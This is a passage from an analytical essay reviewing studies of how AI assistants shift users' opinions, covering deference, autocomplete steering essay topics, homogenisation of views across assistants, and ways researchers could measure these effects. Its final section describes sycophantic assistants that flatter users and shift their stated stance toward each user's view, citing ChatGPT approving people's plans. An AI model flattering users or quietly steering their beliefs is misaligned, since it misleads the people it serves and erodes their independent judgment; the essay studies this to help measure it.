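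When the AI's arguments mentioned participants' own lives, participants didn't rate it as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent, but they said it influenced them more (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5). This makes it less likely that they moved because they saw the AI as a greater authority. Some may have moved for good reasons. For example, a person's age affects how much risk she should take with her savings, and the AI may have helped her see how the facts applied to her. Others may have moved because the argument felt like it was about them. Researchers could test this by adding true but irrelevant personal details, such as a participant's home town, and seeing whether they influence people as much.

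Rahman and colleagues also found that people who began further from the AI's ranking moved further toward it, although they judged its advice less correct. They had further to move, as in Eder and colleagues' experiment, so this is not clear evidence of deference. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones, but they may have deferred more or had more to learn.

### Suggestions that arrive before the user's own thoughts

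Autocomplete can suggest text before a user has worked out her own view, whereas in a conversation she at least begins with one. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant that gave either positive or critical suggestions. Immediately afterwards, the researchers replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking.

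Writers said they stopped forming their own ideas when a suggestion appeared, because they had to read it. They began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic. They often accepted text as long as it didn't contradict their views, then reworded it and added their own experiences. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another took the assistant's vocabulary as a sign that it had researched the subject, and after a few sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

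Almost all the users felt in control, since they could reject or change anything. Those who disagreed with the assistant still followed its lead in a way, because they wrote about the topics it raised in order to argue against it.

Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment to see whether this happened on a larger scale. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the words people typed themselves by 1.65. If the chance of a topic appearing were normally 20% in both cases, it would rise to about 50% for the whole essay and 29% for the writer's own words.

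Bhat and colleagues caution that this work is not strictly causal. The assistant continues what the writer has already typed, so someone about to write on loneliness is more likely to see a suggestion about it, and the odds therefore probably overstate the assistant's influence. But writers were assigned to the critical assistant at random, and their essays contained more about addiction and bullying than those in the positive group, so the assistant must have had some effect on what people wrote about.

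This influence is hard to classify as either deference or learning. A writer who agrees with a suggestion about bullying has assessed a reason, but she didn't choose which reasons to consider, and neither did the user who heard a one-sided case. In the experiment on animal suffering, this kind of influence would fall within the 8 points that come from the choice of arguments.

### From factual questions to moral ones

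Most of this evidence concerns puzzles, law, politics or conspiracy theories. The design that varies only the verdict works just as well on moral questions, since researchers don't need to know the right answer to compare 57 with 53. Comparing right and wrong advice is much harder on moral questions, because nobody can grade the assistant's view of animal suffering as right or wrong.

If researchers tested users on moral questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, users would know the answers before they started. Their resistance to an assistant that got those questions wrong would therefore be weak evidence of how they would judge an argument about experiments on pigs.

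Researchers can also compare assistants that contradict each other, without knowing which is right. In Lyu and colleagues' second study, the utilitarian assistant raised people's tendency to judge by consequences about as much as the deontological one lowered it. If one of these principles is correct, many people moved away from it. Similarly, the assistant in the conspiracy experiments was equally persuasive on both sides. But utilitarianism and deontology both have good arguments behind them, so people who weighed the arguments carefully might also move about equally in each direction.

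The test of strong and weak arguments transfers better. A farmer and a vegetarian who disagree about pigs may still agree that an argument is circular, or that a celebrity's diet proves nothing, so they could screen the arguments together before the experiment. Researchers in Petty and Cacioppo's tradition usually identify strong arguments by asking people which ones they find convincing. That would be a mistake here, because the wrong but extremely persuasive arguments Wei Dai fears would count as strong, and the people they fooled would seem to be reasoning well.

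On moral questions, people might defer less because they have firm feelings about right and wrong, or more because they get no feedback. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, users moved less on opinions than on facts, but that doesn't show how much of either shift was deference.

The results on factual claims apply most directly to the factual claims within moral arguments. The experiments suggest that if the assistant tells a user that pigs can anticipate pain, she will often believe it whether or not it is true.

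She may also be less willing to stay undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. On a factual question, researchers can measure the resulting loss of accuracy. On a moral question, "I don't know" may be the most reasonable answer she could give, but a scale from 0 to 100 can't record it, because a user who rates the claim 50 may be undecided or may firmly believe that animal suffering matters about half as much.

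## What the spread of resulting views shows

Suppose many people discuss the claim about animal suffering with an assistant whose stance is 80, some starting near 10 and others near 90. If the assistant improves their thinking without imposing its opinion, they should not all end up near 80. They differ in their values, their experience of animals and their views on what people owe their own species, and better thinking should leave many of those differences in place. So researchers can also look for deference by comparing the spread of opinions before and after the conversations.

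This proposal suits moral questions better than factual ones. If people are estimating how much of the Earth's surface is water, a good tool should bring almost everyone close to 71%, and a wide spread would mean the tool had failed. But if Carlsmith is right to doubt that there is a single correct way to extend moral practice to a new case, people who reason well from different starting points should often reach different views. Someone who thinks there is one right answer about animals would expect good reasoning to bring people together, and would worry less about a narrow spread.

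If every user simply moved the same share of the way toward the assistant, the spread would shrink by a predictable amount. Call that share w, which is each user's gap closure. Then

after = before + w × (80 − before) = (1 − w) × before + w × 80

If every user closes the same fraction w of the gap to the assistant's stance, the difference between any two users shrinks to (1 − w) times its old size, so the variance shrinks to (1 − w)² times its old size. The user who went from 40 to 55 closed 0.375 of the gap. If everyone closed the same fraction, a variance of 400 would fall to 0.625² × 400, or about 156. The result would be the same with an assistant at 20, because the stance affects only where people gather.

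Spread can also shrink without deference. In the forums that Goyal and colleagues studied, people who only answered the survey twice also agreed more the second time. The ends of the scale also limit spread. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that average 50 can have a variance as high as 2,500, but ratings that average 90 can't have a variance above 900. If good arguments convinced a group, its ratings would bunch up near the top and their spread would fall, even if nobody had deferred.

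### Why total spread is not enough

Suppose researchers randomly give half of the users assistant A and half assistant B, which comes from a different company. Both groups start with an average of 50 and a variance of 400. The table shows two possible results.

| | Average with A | Average with B | Variance inside each group | Total variance | Share explained by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
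| Before | 50 | 50 | 400 | 400 | none |
| Case one | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 | half |
| Case two | 60 | 60 | 200 | 200 | none |

The total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. In case one, the group averages of 40 and 60 are each 10 points from the overall average of 50, which adds 10² = 100 to the 100 within the groups, for a total of 200. In case two, the group averages are the same, so the total is just the 200 within the groups.

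Half of the original spread has gone in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the total couldn't tell them apart. But in case one, half of the remaining spread depends on which assistant a person got. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average user of B rates the claim higher than about 98% of A's users do. This is Cohen's worry about Oxford and Harvard, applied to assistants. In case two, knowing which assistant someone used doesn't help predict her opinion.

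Case one shows that the assistants, and not just the users' own thinking, helped determine people's final views, but like any stance effect, it doesn't prove that anyone deferred. Case two is what one would expect if both assistants had helped people see the same considerations, though it has a less flattering explanation too.

In real experiments the share would usually be much smaller than half. Suppose the two groups end 12 points apart, as in the earlier example of assistants on opposite sides, and the variance inside each group is still 400. The difference between the group averages then adds only 36, so the choice of assistant accounts for about 8% of the total variance. A 12-point difference is still a large effect for a choice of app, so researchers should report the difference in points alongside the share. Chance alone produces a share slightly above zero even when the assistants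 have no influence, about 1% with two groups of 50 people.

### When agreement makes a group more accurate

On questions with known answers, researchers can check whether a group that comes to agree also gets closer to the truth. The arithmetic is simple:

average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance

Suppose the truth is 60, and a group's answers average 50 with a variance of 400. The members' average squared error is 100 + 400 = 500. If they listen to one another and their answers move closer together, with the variance falling to 100 and the average staying at 50, their average squared error falls to 200. The typical member is now closer to the truth and might reasonably credit this to listening, but the group's average is still off by 10.

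Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, for numerical estimates about geography and crime statistics, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Depending on the question, they saw none of the others' answers, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. Seeing other people's estimates narrowed the spread and made people more confident, but did not make the group as a whole more accurate. As the estimates converged, the truth was more often near the edge of their range, so anyone who consulted the group would have got a misleadingly narrow set of answers.

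Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that a group's average answer can become more accurate as its members' answers become more alike. They recruited 1,360 people online, put them into groups of 40, and had them estimate quantities three times. Accuracy improved in this way in the groups where everyone had four neighbours and saw those neighbours' average answer.

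The groups improved because people whose first answers were better tended to change them less. Suppose the truth is 100, and two people guess 95 and 55. If the better guesser moves a tenth of the way toward the other and the worse one moves halfway, they end at 91 and 75. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 to 16, and their average has risen from 75 to 83.

Becker and colleagues also ran groups in which one person at the centre of the network influenced everyone else. These groups moved toward the central person's estimate, becoming more accurate if it lay in the direction of the truth and less accurate if it didn't. An assistant that everyone consults is in much the same position, though it is probably better informed than a participant the researchers placed there.

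Researchers could look for the same mechanism in conversations with an assistant by checking whether, on factual questions, users with more accurate first answers move less toward the assistant's answer when it is wrong. They can't do this for the claim about animal suffering because they can't identify the users who started with more accurate ratings. If the spread of moral opinions fell, the group might have become more accurate, as Becker's did, or only more alike, as Lorenz's did, and the ratings would look the same in both cases.

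Discussion does not have to narrow the spread of views very much. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, 2022) examined the small groups in 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs. If group pressure were driving opinion change, members of a group should routinely have ended up more alike. The researchers found only faint homogenisation, and no routine shift toward extreme positions or the views of socially advantaged members. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, so a sceptic might want someone else to repeat the analysis. The result also depends on the polls' design, which includes moderators and balanced briefing materials that most conversations lack.

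Still, these groups are a useful comparison for assistants because they show that people can discuss a question for hours, and change their minds, while keeping nearly all of their differences. If twenty minutes with an assistant removed half of the spread, as in both cases in the table, the assistant would be having an effect that moderated discussion usually doesn't have.

### Variety in what people write with AI

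Few experiments have measured the spread of opinions after people talk to an assistant. More have measured the variety of what people write with one, and of these, *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing assistants. It analysed short essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay. Some wrote alone, some got brief feedback from either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as they wrote, and some had both models at once with different jobs. On the argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

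The researchers used a language model to extract three to five main points from each essay, then converted the points to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for those with one AI assistant and 0.737 for those with two. Both groups with AI wrote better essays than those who wrote alone.

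Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair of assistants preserved the diversity of ideas, but the evidence is thin. The difference between one assistant and none was small. It was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but would not have been after a standard correction for the three comparisons they made. The difference between one assistant and two was not significant (p = 0.065). The group with two assistants also differed from the group with one in both the number of models and the division of roles, so the experiment can't show which mattered. About 41% of the people recruited did not produce two usable essays, and the researchers suspect that many were automated accounts. If some of the remaining people who were supposed to write alone secretly used AI, their essays would have been more alike than unassisted ones.

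The most useful comparison for the test in the table would be within the group that had one assistant. If Claude users' essays resembled one another more than they resembled GPT-5.2 users' essays, the result would be like case one. Kumar and colleagues pooled the two sets of users, so we can't make this comparison from their figures.

A second paper, *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), cannot fully answer the question in its title because no student in it used AI. Instead, GPT-5-mini rewrote 1,375 existing student essays on car-free cities and the US Electoral College under three fixed instructions. These were to improve the essay, to strengthen its argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and to rewrite it in the model's own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on several qualities.

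The rewritten essays were much more alike in how well their parts connected, with the variance of that score falling by 68% to 78%. Essays that had started with low, middling and high scores of about 2.1, 2.9 and 3.5 out of 5 all ended near 4.1 after the plain request for improvement. But the variance in how many viewpoints the essays covered, and how well they combined them, rose by 30% with the plain request and by 46% with the free rewrite. The variance in depth of argument fell by about half with either of those instructions, while it rose by 89% when the model had to strengthen the argument.

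AI can narrow one feature of people's writing while widening another, and the effect depends heavily on the request. The size of these effects is less informative about students, who would each word their requests differently and reject some of the changes. The scores also describe single essays. If the model had added the same two viewpoints to every essay on car-free cities, the essays would have scored higher for viewpoints, but the scores would not have shown that the additions were identical.

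*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks at the longer run, and at the kind of feedback loop between people and models that Sourati and colleagues fear. It includes a mathematical model of a group of N agents, counting both people and AI. The outcome depends on how much the people trust the AI and how much the AI trusts the people, written λ₁ and λ₂. The critical point is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

The critical point is roughly where a belief that goes from people to the AI and back returns at full strength, so that the group starts treating its own belief as new evidence. With one AI and 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is enough to reach it. In simulations just below the critical point, at 0.9 of full strength, the group's belief approached the truth. Just above it, at 1.1, all 15 simulations settled on a false value.

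The paper proposes loss of diversity in a group as the observable sign of lock-in. It also reports sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of real conversations with GPT models after new versions were released. These drops fit the hypothesis, but there was no comparison group of people without the new versions. A release may also attract different users or lead people to use the model for different tasks, and a request for help with a spreadsheet doesn't reveal much about anyone's beliefs. The measure has a further problem in the mathematical model, where a group that settles on the truth also loses diversity.

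### When the assistants share opinions

In case two, users of different assistants ended up with the same views, but this doesn't rule out deference. If A and B both had a stance of 80 and users of each moved partway toward it without thinking, the choice of assistant would explain none of the variance in their views. Comparing assistants can only reveal influence that differs between them. DeliberationBench found that its six assistants had similar influence, which could have been because users responded to the same good reasons or because the models had the same leanings.

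*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known argument that models are alike. It asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. It also scored the similarity of the models' answers to the same prompt, on a scale like the one Kumar and colleagues used, and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11.

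Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the baseline of 0.11 was too low. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format, so they will score well above 0.11 even if their ideas have nothing in common. Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original paper, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models are probably more alike than sharing a prompt would explain, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

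In the original data, Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers to check, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Kumar and colleagues' experiment has an advantage here because some of its writers answered the same prompts without an assistant.

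A simpler method doesn't use similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to reply with one word to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When models avoided the most popular answer, they usually agreed on the second. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

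Parikh also compared the models with American undergraduates who had listed examples of the same categories about twenty years earlier. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. In 14 categories, counting each model once, as each person was, the models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally popular answers would be, while people's were as varied as 8.9 would be. The students listed as many examples as they could, so the procedures differed, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution.

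This may well be true of trees, but it's less clearly true of moral views. When Parikh asked the models to name a virtue, the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23% of answers, making virtue one of the least concentrated categories. When asked to name a country, the models were less uniform than people, 66% of whom named their own.

Two other results concern something closer to judgments. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' ratings of emotions with people's and found an average correlation of 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. Parikh also cites a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which reports that models rank things in the world almost identically when they have to choose between options. If so, users of different assistants could easily pick up the same values.

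Shi and Haupt (2026) used models to simulate philosophers in *The collapse of heterogeneity in silicon philosophers*. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a paper on simulating survey respondents, cites their finding that the simulated philosophers' answers correlate too strongly across questions. A real philosopher's view of free will tells you a little about her view of the mind, but among the simulated philosophers this connection is too strong.

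This need not conflict with *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), where a population of simulated physicists and philosophers of science gave answers that differed from those of the real groups by only 8% to 9% on average. A simulation can match people on each question and still get the connections between questions wrong. Suppose half of a group accepts claim X and half accepts claim Y. If the two claims are unrelated, a quarter of the group accepts both. In a simulation where the claims are always accepted or rejected together, half of the group accepts both and the other half accepts neither. The simulation has the right total for each claim, but only two of the four combinations of views.

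These studies asked models to imitate people, not to give users their own opinions, but they suggest an effect worth measuring in users. An assistant whose opinions on different questions tend to go together might lead someone who has raised her rating for animal suffering to accept a whole utilitarian outlook. If this happened to many users, answers to each question might stay as varied as before while the number of distinct outlooks fell. Researchers could detect this by checking whether users' answers to different questions correlate more strongly after the conversations than before.

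An experiment on how much an assistant changes the spread of views would need real users, because simulated users would greatly overstate the effect. In the paper on survey simulation, simulated Americans reacted far too strongly to messages. The framing of a news story shifted real people's opinions by about 0.1 standard deviations, but shifted those of the ordinary simulated respondents by 0.45 or 0.64, depending on the model.

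The simplest way to learn more from comparing assistants is to measure each one's stance beforehand and use questions on which they disagree. If A's stance is 40 and B's is 80, users who start at 50 and close 0.375 of the gap between their view and their assistant's would end at about 46 with A and 61 with B. If the two groups instead ended at the same average, it would be hard to claim that they had followed their assistants. If the stances were 75 and 80, the same amount of following would leave the groups less than 2 points apart, and researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could also include a group that reads balanced material written by people, to see where users end up without a model, though people and models may still lean the same way.

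### Same conclusion, different reasons

A group's ratings don't show the reasons behind them. Suppose 100 people all rate the claim about animal suffering near 60. Some might think that pain is equally bad in any creature, while others have kept dogs or believe that God gave people a duty to care for animals. Another 100 people might also rate it near 60, but all for the one reason their assistant gave them. The second group is more fragile, like the voters with a shared adviser. If somebody found a flaw in that reason, all 100 would have grounds to change their minds, and nobody in the group would have been well placed to notice the flaw before then.

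Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, tried to measure reasons and conclusions separately in a pilot study with 29 people. Participants read about a company that knew of a defect in its product but had not fully disclosed it to customers. They then wrote about what the company should do, objections to their position, and other ways to look at the problem. Ten people could not use AI, ten could choose to, and nine had to. Three coders who did not know which group a response came from counted its distinct perspectives, such as legal, technical or customer perspectives.

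Most people in all three groups thought the company should disclose the defect. Those who had to use AI named 2.30 perspectives on average, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. Choi suggests that AI may broaden the way people explore a problem without changing what they decide.

People agreed on disclosure with or without AI, so their agreement doesn't show that AI makes people's conclusions more alike. Choi had deliberately picked a dilemma on which most people would agree. The difference in perspectives is more interesting but uncertain. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, so people willing to sign up for a study requiring AI may have differed from the rest. Scores in the group required to use AI also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.72, and a comparison with the group without AI that allows for this gives a p-value of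 only about 0.04. In the group that could choose, just one person reported using AI, so the study provides little evidence about people who use it voluntarily.

Another limitation is that Choi counted perspectives per person, which doesn't measure how much they vary across a group. Suppose ten people ask an assistant about the defect, and each names the same three perspectives it listed. Each scores 3, but the group has only three perspectives. If ten other people each think of one perspective on their own, all different, the group has ten even though each person scores 1. By Choi's measure, the first group's reasoning is broader, although it is less varied. To test whether an assistant narrows a group's reasons, researchers would have to count them across people, the way Parikh calculated how many equally popular answers the models were using.

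People can also repeat a reason without having assessed it. Choi asked participants to write in their own words, but someone can paraphrase a list as easily as copy it. Asking participants for their reasons again a few weeks later, without the assistant, would be more informative, because they should be better able to explain reasons they thought of themselves than ones they had only repeated.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

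Variety among users' views would be a good sign if it came from their own thinking, but an assistant can also preserve it by flattering them. Suppose half of the users start at 30 and half at 70, which gives a variance of 400. A sycophantic assistant tells each user they have a point and supplies a few arguments for their existing view. The users at 30 move to 25 and those at 70 move to 75, so the variance grows to 625. If both companies' assistants flatter their users equally, it makes no difference which one a person uses, so the assistant explains none of the variance. This is an excellent result by the table's standards, even though no user has faced an objection.

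The danger is realistic because ChatGPT readily approved of people's plans in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment. Hewitt and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy caused the slight rise in the spread of views after the conversations in their study.

Flattery can also hide deference. Suppose that, in the same population, half of the users at each starting point move a fifth of the way toward an assistant whose stance is 50, ending at 34 and 66. The assistant flatters the other half, who end at about 27 and 73. The variance is 256 among the followers and about 544 among the flattered, so it is still 400 overall. A researcher who compared only the spread before and after would detect neither effect.

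Goyal and colleagues measured whether people changed places in how strongly they supported a proposal, and that measure would work somewhat better here. Flattery leaves users in the same order, and so does deference if everyone moves the same share of the way toward the assistant's opinion. If users were reconsidering, some who started below others should finish above them. Researchers would still need a comparison group that rated the claim twice without a conversation, as in that study.

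Raters can check the assistant more directly by reading transcripts. If they placed its stance at about 35 with users who began at 30 and at about 65 with users who began at 70, it would be shifting its stance toward the users' views. A good tutor would also say different things to the two groups, since they need to hear different objections, but her own position would stay the same.

Researchers can also ask each user afterwards for the best case against her own view, and have people who hold the opposite view judge it. A farmer who had thought hard about animals could put the vegetarian's case well enough for a vegetarian to recognise it, even if his own rating had not moved, but one who had only heard praise for his opinion probably could not. Choi's pilot faintly suggests that assistants may not help much with this. The people who had to use AI named many more perspectives than those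 without it, but gave only slightly more arguments against their own position (1.96 compared with 1.47), a difference that chance could easily produce. An agreeable assistant would have that effect, though Choi points out that the dilemma may not have left much to say on the other side.
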